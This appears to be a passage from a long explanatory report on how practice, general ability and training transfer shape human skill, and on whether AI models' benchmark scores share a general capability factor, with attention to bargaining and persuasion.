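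The 61% depends heavily on that correction. People don't remember exactly how much they practised ten years ago, and these errors make practice look less important than it is. Ericsson and Harwell assume that 60% of the variance in people's estimates reflects real differences in practice. Dividing 29% by 0.6 gives 48%, and the rest of the increase presumably comes from a similar correction for errors in measuring performance. If 80% of the variance reflected real differences, the first step would give only 36%.

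Ericsson and Harwell are right that watching television is not practice, but their stricter definition is less convincing. They reserve the term "deliberate practice" for training a teacher has designed for a particular learner, but Macnamara and Maitra quote earlier papers in which Ericsson included activities performers designed for themselves. The Berlin students had estimated all the time they spent practising alone, whoever designed the practice. Macnamara and Maitra asked separately about practice designed by a teacher. It explained no more of the difference between the groups than practising alone did, and the violinists rated it as slightly less useful.

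Even the 29% may overstate the effect of practice. A child who improves quickly has more reason to keep going, and her parents have more reason to pay for lessons, so talent may lead to practice as well as the other way round. On the other hand, hours are a crude measure, since an hour spent fixing a weakness helps more than an hour of playing through familiar pieces. Ericsson and Harwell report that chess players needed from 1,612 to 14,196 hours of practice alone to become masters. They also cite a study in which older professional pianists, who had practised for an average of 57,739 hours, played no better than young ones, who had averaged 17,927. None of this supports the popular rule that 10,000 hours make an expert, which Ericsson himself rejected.

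### When does experience produce skill?

The figure of less than 1% for professions matters most for bargaining and persuasion, because people mostly learn these at work. It may be so low because practice and performance are both hard to measure in a profession, or because much professional experience teaches people little. Ericsson thought that doing a routine job competently may bring no further improvement.

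In a joint 2009 paper, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for experience to produce intuition that can be trusted. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, and Klein for studying people whose intuition he admired, such as experienced fire commanders. The first condition is that the field must have regular patterns, so that what the expert notices reliably indicates what will happen. The second is that the expert must have had enough chance to learn these patterns, with quick, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions. Forecasting politics many years ahead fails the first, and no amount of experience can make up for that. Kahneman and Klein warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

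Dealing with people partly meets the first condition. People differ, but most dislike being insulted and want to know what they will get out of a deal. Ordinary conversation also gives quick feedback, because we can see a friend's face fall as soon as we say the wrong thing.

The feedback is much worse when the aim is to get the best possible deal or to change someone's mind permanently. In the earlier example of the house whose seller would accept $480,000, a buyer who pays $490,000 will probably never learn that she could have paid $10,000 less, and she may think she bargained very well. Someone who talks a friend out of a political opinion may not hear that the friend changed back a month later. Detectives often don't find out which suspects lied to them.

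Feedback can also mislead. If a car salesman believes that young couples never buy, he will make less effort with them and sell them fewer cars. The couples who leave without buying then seem to confirm his belief, and after twenty years he may be very sure of it even though it was never true.

Even quick and accurate feedback may not be enough to learn from if luck plays a large part in each result. Suppose a salesperson closes 10% of calls with one pitch and would close 12% with another. The second pitch would bring a fifth more sales, but she would need about 3,800 calls with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At 20 calls a day, this would take her more than a year and a half, if she kept careful records and changed nothing else. A company with a hundred salespeople calling at the same rate could run the same test in four days.

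People who try to influence others for a living could learn more from their experience than most of them do. After a negotiation exercise, the teacher can tell each side what the other would have accepted, which real negotiators seldom learn. A con artist finds out without a teacher whether the victim paid. An AI model that talks to thousands of people a day could in principle provide enough data to compare two pitches within hours, but it would learn from them only if someone recorded who was persuaded and trained it on the results.

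## Does general ability still matter among people who have practised?

SF, the student who learned to remember 82 digits, got round a limit on short-term memory that nearly everyone has. Ericsson thought that experts in other fields do something similar. In his view, beginners rely on their general abilities, but these matter less as people acquire the field's knowledge and methods, and may eventually stop mattering. In a 2007 article for the *Harvard Business Review*, he and two co-authors denied that experts with higher IQs perform any better, citing medicine and chess among their examples. If the same is true of negotiation, a highly intelligent newcomer has an advantage over other newcomers but not, in the long run, over a less intelligent colleague who practises just as much.

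### Chess and music

Chess is a good test of this because tournament ratings measure skill objectively. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies of 1,779 players. After Burgoyne and colleagues corrected the analysis in 2018, the average correlation between mental abilities and chess skill was 0.22, so ability explains about 5% of the variance in skill. For fluid ability, the corrected correlation was 0.33 among unranked players but only 0.10 among ranked ones.

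This seems to fit Ericsson's prediction, but nearly all the ranked players were adults and nearly all the unranked ones were children. Researchers also measured skill differently in the two groups, using ratings for ranked players and mostly a chess test for unranked ones. Either difference might explain the gap. The ranked players were also unusually similar in skill, which weakens correlations. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 148 points instead of the usual 200, but adjusting for this would raise their correlation only from 0.10 to about 0.13.

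Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet's *Does Chess Need Intelligence?* studied 57 children at school chess clubs in Oxfordshire, who kept diaries of how much they practised. Practice was the best predictor of skill, but among children of the same age and sex who had practised equally, those with higher IQs still did better on two of the three measures of skill.

Among the 23 boys who regularly played in competitions, however, IQ and chess rating correlated at −0.51, so the stronger players tended to have lower IQs. This doesn't mean that intelligence made them worse at chess. The 23 boys had an average IQ of 133, against 114 for the other children. A boy of average intelligence could probably reach this group only by practising a great deal, whereas a very clever one could get there with less practice. Within the group, IQ and practice correlated at −0.44. Since practice mattered more than IQ, the less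 clever boys tended to have higher ratings. Among boys who had practised equally, the correlation between IQ and rating would have been about −0.3, which could be due to chance in such a small group.

Something similar may happen among adults. People who are bad at chess tend to give it up, so those who still play in tournaments are either talented or unusually willing to practise. A study of these players can find little relation between intelligence and skill even if intelligence helped many of them reach tournament level.

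In music, general ability seems to help even players with a lot of practice. Meinz and Hambrick (2010), in *Deliberate Practice Is Necessary but Not Sufficient to Explain Individual Differences*, tested how well 57 pianists played from a score they had never seen. The pianists' practice ranged from 260 to more than 31,000 hours, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Psychologists Defend The Importance Of General Abilities*. Practice explained 45% of the variance in their performance, and working memory explained another 7.4%. Practice and working memory were almost unrelated in this group, so these shares correspond to correlations of about 0.67 and 0.27. Working memory helped the experienced pianists about as much as it helped the beginners.

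Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that experts may be able to do without general ability in chess but not in fast-moving activities like sight-reading. A sight-reading pianist has to keep the coming notes in mind while playing the current ones, and practising other pieces doesn't make a new one familiar. Face-to-face bargaining is similar, since neither side knows what the other will say next. If the suggestion is right, general ability might still help experienced negotiators.

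*Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reviews 15 studies that tested whether ability matters less as people become more expert. In three it did, in ten it apparently did not, and the other two were unclear. But most of the studies were too small to detect anything less than a dramatic change. In one of the ten, spatial ability correlated at 0.39 with the performance of 48 less experienced surgeons and at 0.02 with that of 45 more experienced ones. Hambrick and colleagues counted this study as evidence against a change because the drop, though large, fell just short of statistical significance.

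One of the three positive results came from a study of 67 people with varying knowledge of geology, who mapped the bedrock of an area from the rocks visible at the surface. Good spatial ability helped people draw accurate maps if they knew little geology, but it made no difference if they knew a lot.

### Does experience at work make ability less important?

Studies of ordinary jobs are much larger. Hambrick and colleagues analysed data on 10,088 members of the US armed forces in 31 jobs. All had taken a test of verbal and mathematical ability, and examiners had later watched them do tasks from their jobs.

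| Experience in the job | Correlation between ability and performance |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 0.34 |
| 1–2 years | 0.21 |
| 2–3 years | 0.19 |
| More than 3 years | 0.22 |

Ability mattered most in the first year, and its importance hardly changed after that. An earlier analysis of data from the same project found that the lowest-scoring group never performed as well as the highest-scoring group had in its first year. In civilian data, which cover longer careers, ability still correlated at 0.20 with supervisors' ratings among 879 workers with more than ten years' experience.

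Ericsson could reply that these people had experience but little deliberate practice, so the military data can't show whether ability would still matter among army cooks who had trained as hard as concert violinists. But few people train that hard at bargaining or persuasion either, so the military data may be a better guide to these skills than studies of musicians.

Ability can also affect how much people learn from experience. In another study of soldiers, test scores correlated at 0.46 with knowledge of the job. If clever soldiers perform better partly because they have learned more, comparing soldiers with equal knowledge leaves out some of the benefit of being clever. The study of geologists may have left out the same benefit, since some of them may have become knowledgeable thanks to abilities that no longer made a difference once they were experts.

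### What is range restriction?

In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (1998), Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of research and put the correlation between general ability tests and later job performance at 0.51. Psychologists had cited this figure for more than twenty years when Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reduced it to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). Most of the disagreement is about range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when researchers study only people within a narrow band of ability.

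In the invented example near the start of this report, five people's scores in mathematics and bargaining correlated at 0.6. Suppose a company hires the three who are best at mathematics, Chloe, Dev and Eve. Chloe is the worst of the three at both, but Eve beats Dev at mathematics and Dev beats Eve at bargaining. The correlation among the three is only 0.14. A psychologist who studied the company's employees might conclude that mathematics had little to do with bargaining, because the company didn't hire the people who were bad at both.

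In larger groups the effect is usually less extreme. If an employer hires the half of applicants who score highest on a test, the standard deviation of scores among the people hired is about 0.6 of what it was among all applicants. A correlation of 0.5 among all applicants then becomes about 0.33 among the people hired. Researchers who know how much the spread of scores has shrunk can reverse the calculation to estimate the correlation among all applicants.

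The spread of test scores shrinks much less if the employer chooses people in another way, such as by interview. Suppose interview ratings correlate at 0.5 with the test, which is about as high as such correlations get, and the employer hires the 30% who interview best. Some of the people hired will have poor test scores, so the standard deviation falls only to 0.9 of its value among all applicants.

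### How 0.51 became 0.31

Schmidt and Hunter took their figure from Hunter's earlier analysis of 515 studies by the US Employment Service. In jobs of medium complexity, test scores and supervisors' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, so Hunter divided the correlation by the square root of 0.6, the assumed reliability of the ratings, which raised it to 0.36. He then corrected for range restriction, which raised it to 0.51.

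For the second correction, Hunter needed to know how widely scores varied among applicants, but the studies had no such data. He instead used the variation among workers in all the jobs combined, and concluded that the standard deviation among employees in a typical study was 67% of the standard deviation among applicants. Sackett and colleagues argue that this is implausible. Most of the studies tested people who already had the job, and none of the employers had used the test scores to hire them. The spread could have shrunk that much only if employers had generally selected people using another measure that correlated with the test at 0.8 or more.

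A later set of 264 similar studies gave a ratio of 0.94 rather than 0.67. With that ratio, Hunter's second correction would have raised the correlation only from 0.36 to about 0.38. Sackett and colleagues chose not to correct for range restriction. They reached 0.31 by averaging results for jobs of every complexity with results from Britain and the rest of Europe.

If there was any range restriction, leaving the figure uncorrected must make it too low. Sackett and colleagues accept this, but they prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate. They seem right about Hunter's correction, and newer data suggest the correlation may now be even lower. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections.

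A better objection from defenders of ability tests is that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of how well people work. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a US Army study in which ability correlated at only 0.15 with what supervisors' and peers' ratings had in common, but at 0.65 with soldiers' measured proficiency. Both figures are corrected for range restriction. But 0.65 is unusually high. Hambrick and colleagues report a typical correlation of 0.38 between ability and hands-on tests in 23 military jobs, after the same kind of correction. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) still supports using the tests. Sackett and colleagues also support using them, but consider them less accurate than psychologists used to believe.

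The size of the correlation makes a practical difference. Suppose one in five applicants would do a job well, and the employer hires the 10% who score highest on a test. With a correlation of 0.5, 52% of the people hired will do well. With a correlation of 0.3, 37% will, which is still nearly twice the 20% the employer would get by choosing at random.

Employers want to know how well a test predicts performance among their applicants. To find out whether general ability helps with many kinds of task, we need to compare people in general, including those who would never apply. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, found that applicants for the same kind of job have become more alike in ability over the decades. They think this is because more people now go to university and employers ask for degrees, so education has already sorted people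 by ability before they apply. At the extremes of their comparison, the share of variance in performance that ability explained, after corrections, fell from 42.3% to 2.6%. If their explanation is right, ability may matter as much to the work as it ever did, even though it is now a weaker predictor of which applicant will do best.

### Do differences still matter among the very able?

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth provides evidence that greater intelligence helps even among very clever people, contrary to the view that it helps scientists only up to a point. Researchers gave the SAT, an American university entrance test, to gifted children aged 13 or younger and followed more than 2,300 who scored in the top 1%. Hambrick and colleagues report that those ahead of 99.9% of their age group were about five times as likely as those ahead of 99.1% to later publish in a scientific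 or technical journal, and about three times as likely to be awarded a patent.

On an IQ scale, these positions correspond to about 146 and 135, a gap as big as the one between an average person and someone ahead of three-quarters of the population. Greater ability may not have caused the whole difference in achievement, because a child with a higher score may also get into a better university or be more likely to choose a scientific career.

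In 2007 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported that the participants' overall ability predicted how much they achieved, while the balance between their verbal and mathematical scores predicted the field. Those who were relatively better at mathematics more often achieved something in science or technology, and those relatively better with words more often did so in the humanities or as writers. The balance might affect what people are good at, what they enjoy, or both. Two people with the same high general ability could therefore excel at very different things.

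### Why the best in a field are seldom the cleverest

Even if ability helps, the best performers in a field need not be among the cleverest people unless ability and skill are very strongly correlated. Suppose that the correlation is 0.3 and that both follow a bell curve. The top 1% in skill are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in skill. We would expect their average ability to be 0.3 times that, or 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 112. About one person in five has an IQ at least that high.

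In a city of 100,000 people who had all taken up the same activity, about 55 of the 1,000 most skilled would also be among the 1,000 highest in general ability. If skill were unrelated to ability, only about ten would be. People in the top 1% in ability would therefore be between five and six times as likely as everyone else to reach the top 1% in skill. But about 945 of the 1,000 most skilled would come from outside the top 1% in ability, and around 200 would be below average.

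Most of the top places go to people outside the top 1% in general ability, because there are 99 times as many of them. Each has a lower chance of reaching the top than someone in that 1%, but some have practised more or have a special gift for the activity. Even with Schmidt and Hunter's correlation of 0.51, the average IQ of the top 1% in skill would be only about 120.

Real fields can differ from this because people don't take them up at random. The competitive chess players in Oxfordshire had an average IQ of 133, but the other children in the chess clubs were also well above average. However, in two small studies, elite Korean Go players had average IQs of about 93.

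Intelligence could therefore help with persuasion even if the most persuasive people are rarely geniuses. If ability correlated with persuasion about as strongly as Sackett and colleagues think it does with job performance, we should expect the top 1% of persuaders to have an average IQ of about 112.

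## Do AI models that are better at one task tend to be better at others?

AI models that are better at one task do tend to be better at others, and more consistently than people. Researchers measure this by treating each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used scores available in March 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the 3,862 models there were slight variations on one another, so Ilić and Gignac kept 591 that seemed distinct. The models' scores on 12 tests of subjects such as algebra, history and medicine were all positively correlated. The correlations averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people, and a single factor explained 66% of the variance in the models' scores.

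The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Measurement error did little to weaken the correlations, because models don't get tired and half the tests had more than 500 questions. Among the six short tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also rather alike. Nine of the 12 came from one benchmark, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and none involved pictures or shapes. But the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard intelligence test, are alike too, and in people they correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

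Ilić and Gignac called what they found "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. A model may get a history question right by working out the answer or by recalling it from its training text, and the score doesn't show which.

### How much do different benchmarks have in common?

Several other studies use principal component analysis, a simpler relative of factor analysis. The researcher expresses every score in standard deviations from the benchmark's average, gives each benchmark a weight, and adds up each model's weighted scores. The first principal component is the total that results from choosing the weights so that the totals differ as much as possible between models. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or bigger weights would always win.)

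Five benchmarks, each with a variance of 1, have a total variance of 5. The first principal component would explain all of it if the benchmarks were perfectly correlated, 60% if every pair correlated at 0.5, and 20% if they were unrelated. Factor analysis would give only 50% when every pair correlated at 0.5, because it leaves out the variance specific to each benchmark. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

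AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. For *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute gathered published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 of them had scores on all five main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first principal component explained 90% of the variance in scores, and the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in it. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used factor analysis on 156 models and ten benchmarks. They found one factor that explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated strongly with it (loadings of 0.77 to 0.94).

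The research organisation Epoch AI found that AI models' scores on benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and programming, had a median correlation of 0.68, not much below the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same field. When it included a wider range of tasks, such as operating a computer, understanding videos and playing games, the component that captured the most variation in scores explained only about half of it.

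Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also examines the second component, which was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were better than expected at operating a computer and worse than expected at video and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scored lowest. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer Claude models, though the shortfall in mathematics had almost disappeared by Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

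*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) instead hides some of the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and predicts them from the rest. The predictions were most accurate when each model was summarised by two numbers. General capability is therefore not the only factor that benchmark scores share, but there don't seem to be many others.

### Did the factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

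Krakauer thinks the general factor peaked in early 2024 and has since declined, based on repeating the analysis within four periods on four of the benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Krakauer, developers all took the same approach until 2024, building bigger models and training them on more text, and then began to specialise.

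The 64% is only suggestive, because it comes from four models. With so few models, the first component explains much of the variance even if the benchmarks are unrelated. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period to remove any real relation between benchmarks. The first component still explained 64% or more of the variance in about one shuffle out of 20. With four models, this would happen by chance more often.

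A fall from 92% to 77% on all five benchmarks is better supported, with seven models in each of the two middle periods. But both periods came before reasoning models, so they can't have caused the fall. Specialisation may not have caused it either. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and models have less room to differ as they approach the maximum, which is a kind of range restriction and weakens correlations. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75% in more recent data, which suggests that the factor persisted after reasoning models arrived.

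Krakauer also claims that, beneath the general factor, models gain some skills at the expense of others. After he subtracted the first component, most correlations between benchmarks were negative, averaging −0.24. But the subtraction alone would produce almost exactly this average, even if no skill harmed another. When five benchmarks have equal weights, subtracting the first component amounts to subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on some benchmarks must then be below it on others, so the remaining scores correlate at about −0.25 on average. The pairs that remained positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

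### Does the factor reflect a shared ability?

Models' scores on different tasks could rise and fall together even if the tasks don't all draw on a common ability. The most obvious possible reason is that models differ in size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks, ranging from following logical arguments to spotting sarcasm. A model's size, measured by how many adjustable numbers it has, explained about 47% of the variance in the largest factor. Kearns concludes that this general factor is mostly a stand-in for size.

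That conclusion seems too strong. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about as high as the average for mental tests in people. Even if size accounted for the whole factor, the factor would still be real. If making a model bigger improves both its history and its algebra, size is a common cause of both skills, as some psychologists think mental speed is in people.

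Release date is a more serious problem because newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the models span enough years. On Krakauer's five benchmarks, date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores. After he removed this trend, all the correlations were still positive, and the first component explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%. Progress over time therefore makes the factor look stronger than it is, but doesn't fully explain it.

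It also makes the factor less useful for comparing the best current models. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 among all models from the past five years, but the current leaders' scores on the first benchmark vary only a quarter as much, the correlation among the leaders would be about 0.3. Even if bargaining skill depended on the general factor, knowing which of two leading models was better at mathematics would tell us little about which was the better negotiator.

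The correlations might also come from differences in how much text developers train their models on and how good that text is. A larger and better collection will probably contain more law, chemistry and algebra, so a model trained on it could do better in all three subjects even if learning one never helped with another.

Finally, developers know which benchmarks people will judge them by, and they train for those benchmarks. The forum post *General capability* argues that an index made from benchmarks measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is a distorted reflection of general capability.

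Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, every skill takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things, and the common factor might be little more than the developer's budget.

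Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer use, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude later improved at mathematics, but that fits either world, since Anthropic may have worked on mathematics directly. A benchmark unlike anything developers had trained for would provide better evidence, if outsiders could identify one. If the general factor predicted scores on that benchmark as accurately as it predicts scores on familiar ones, the contingent world would be hard to defend.

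Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test by giving ten models puzzles adapted from examinations of human patients. Average scores on the puzzles correlated at 0.86 with average scores on ordinary benchmarks, which favours the deep world. The exception was Raven's matrices, one of the best-known measures of fluid ability in people, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. When the patterns were pictures, scores correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence that skill at the picture version is unrelated to the factor.

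### How can one factor coexist with such uneven performance?

The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on this index and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, despite GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

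Performance can also vary widely within a single field. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing the code that serves models to users. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it.

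All of this is consistent with the general factor, because correlations don't depend on how hard each test is. If every model scored 50 points lower on freelance work than on mathematics, the two sets of scores could still be perfectly correlated.

The formula behind Epoch AI's index of general capability makes this easier to see. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives each model a single number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty. The expected score is

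1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table shows the expected scores of three imaginary models on two imaginary benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1.

| Capability | Benchmark with difficulty 135 | Benchmark with difficulty 165 |
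|---|---|---|
| 140 | 62% | 8% |
| 150 | 82% | 18% |
| 160 | 92% | 38% |

Both benchmarks rank the three models in the same order, and all six scores come from one number per model. So the best model has no special talent for the first benchmark, even though it scores 92% there and 38% on the second.

Real models also have their own strengths and weaknesses. If one factor explains 75% of the variance in scores on each of two benchmarks and nothing else links them, about one model in three will have scores that differ by more than 0.7 standard deviations. Gaps this large can reverse the order of two similar models, as when Claude Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 5 on FrontierMath but lost to it on AutomationBench.

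Models' uneven skills look stranger than they are because we expect tasks that are hard for us to be hard for models too. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, puts people and models on the same scales. Most people solve certain abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do no better than chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models do well on the science questions but poorly on the puzzles. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests, so the Lab used four scales, one each for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests.

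By the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81% and human experts 43%. Experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles, and on long practical tasks the best models had just about reached the level of a skilled generalist. The four scales predicted scores held back from the analysis much better than a single scale did, but only 6% of the possible scores were available. The researchers had to add assumptions before repeated runs produced the same four scales. One was that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four in ten runs gave some of the human groups different positions on the scales.

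FrontierMath belongs mainly to the scale for scientific knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index to the scale for long practical tasks. We would expect a person who could solve nearly every FrontierMath problem to learn most office jobs quickly. The same score from a model doesn't justify that expectation, because skills that go together in people may not do so in models.

### Does the factor include skill with people?

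Ilić and Gignac, Krakauer, Kearns, and Haznitrama and colleagues analysed no tests of persuasion or bargaining. The closest was τ-bench, one of Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks, in which the model acts as a customer-service agent. It had a loading of 0.82 on the general factor, which means the factor explained about two-thirds of the variance in its scores. Evidently, a task can involve conversation and still load on the factor. But the customer in τ-bench is another language model playing someone who wants help, whereas negotiators and persuaders deal with people who may resist.

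Researchers could find out more by adding tests of influence to the existing benchmarks. Epoch AI did something similar for cybersecurity, which its general index hardly covered, by adding 34 benchmarks. If the models were of very different ages, skill at persuasion would almost certainly correlate with everything else, because newer models are better at most things. A more informative test would compare models of about the same age and size and see whether the ones that are much better at mathematics are also more persuasive.

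## Does training in one field improve performance in others?

Nineteenth-century teachers often defended Latin on the grounds that pupils who learned to pay close attention to its grammar would pay closer attention to everything else. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practice at one task improves performance at others. In one experiment, people estimated the areas of rectangles, learned the true area after each guess, and became much more accurate. When they then estimated the areas of other shapes, nearly all of them had improved less than with rectangles, and some had not improved at all.

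Practice didn't help equally even with rectangles of almost the same size. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres when the true area was 41, but only 3.1 when it was 42. Four of the six sets of guesses had more large jumps like this than luck could explain.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only if the two have identical elements. For example, someone who learns that she tends to underestimate the areas of rectangles can make the same correction for triangles. On this theory, learning Latin should help with French, because the two languages have many similar words, but not with mathematics.

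The theory can be difficult to test because the shared elements are much harder to list before an experiment than after it. Chess is a better case than most, because researchers know a good deal about what experts learn. Chess masters remember thousands of patterns of pieces, hardly any of which are useful away from the board. If Thorndike and Woodworth were right, chess lessons should do little to improve a child's mathematics.

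### Can training make people cleverer in general?

Sala et al. (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined meta-analyses of programmes meant to improve thinking, including working-memory exercises, chess, music and video games. Working-memory exercises improved performance on other memory tasks, which is near transfer. But the programmes produced little or no far transfer, which is improvement in reasoning, language and other abilities unlike those people had practised. The average far transfer fell to zero once Sala et al. adjusted for placebo effects and for unpublished studies with disappointing results.

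Many studies compare the trained group with people who did nothing special, so a placebo effect can look like a benefit of the training. Children who join a chess club get attention from an enthusiastic teacher and may expect to do better at school. They may then try harder on the final test even if chess taught them nothing useful. To rule this out, researchers use an active control group, which does something equally enjoyable, such as playing draughts. Both groups then have the same reasons to try harder, and the chess players' advantage disappears.

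After these corrections, the results differed no more than chance would produce, whatever the programme or the participants' age. So there was no sign that some programmes worked even though the average effect was zero.

Among children with learning disabilities, working-memory training improved performance by 0.37 standard deviations on memory tasks similar to the training and by 0.02 on dissimilar tasks. The first gain would put an average child ahead of 64% of untrained children, and the second ahead of 51%.

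School is the main exception. The Association for Psychological Science's *One Year of School Comes With an IQ Bump, Meta-Analysis Shows* reports that Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets and found that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by between 1 and 5 points. Some of the studies used changes in the law that kept pupils at school for longer, so the gain in those studies can't have come from cleverer pupils choosing to stay.

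Schooling may raise IQ because there is so much of it. A school year includes about a thousand hours of lessons in many subjects, whereas a brain-training programme may last 20 hours and exercise one skill. Some of the gain may also be near transfer, since schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic and many intelligence tests include both. An extra year of school could therefore raise someone's IQ without making them better at, say, judging whether a seller is bluffing.

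### How can abilities go together if practice doesn't spread?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, yet practice at one rarely improves the others. These findings are compatible because two abilities can be correlated without one improving the other. Similarly, families with big houses tend to have expensive cars because both depend on income, but adding a bedroom to the house doesn't improve the car.

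Chess lessons can add the same amount to every child's knowledge of chess without changing their general ability. The children all get better at chess but not at mathematics, and those with the most general ability still tend to be ahead in both.

The failure of far transfer also suggests that practice adds knowledge and habits specific to the task instead of strengthening the elements of the mind that many tasks share. In the earlier example of Thomson's theory, one test used 60 elements, and about 30 of them also contributed to a second test. If practice at the first test strengthened all 60 equally, half of the gain would carry over to the second. In real experiments, much less carries over when the tasks are dissimilar.

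Mutualism, the theory that abilities help one another grow, predicts some transfer, but perhaps too little for a short experiment to detect. In the simulation by van der Maas and colleagues, each of 16 abilities slightly boosted the others. If training improved one ability by a point, each of the other 15 would eventually gain about a sixth of a point. A study that lasted a few weeks and tested one other ability could easily miss this gain. Years of lessons in many subjects, while the mind is still developing, would have a much larger effect, which fits the results on schooling.

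### What does a language model gain from training on mathematics?

A program that learns a single game is an extreme case of narrow training. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess, shogi and Go better than any human by playing against itself. But its makers trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not take a Go board as input.

A language model takes in every task as text and uses one set of adjustable numbers for all of them. Training it on mathematics therefore changes some of the numbers it uses for law or conversation. This can help if the tasks share a useful step, such as checking an answer before giving it. But unlike a person, who doesn't forget French after taking up chess, a language model can lose one skill while it learns another.

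Both things happened when Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. The model had received no post-training. One copy learned by imitation (supervised fine-tuning). It practised reproducing a larger model's solutions, but only those with correct answers. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

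| Test | Before training (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Advanced science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

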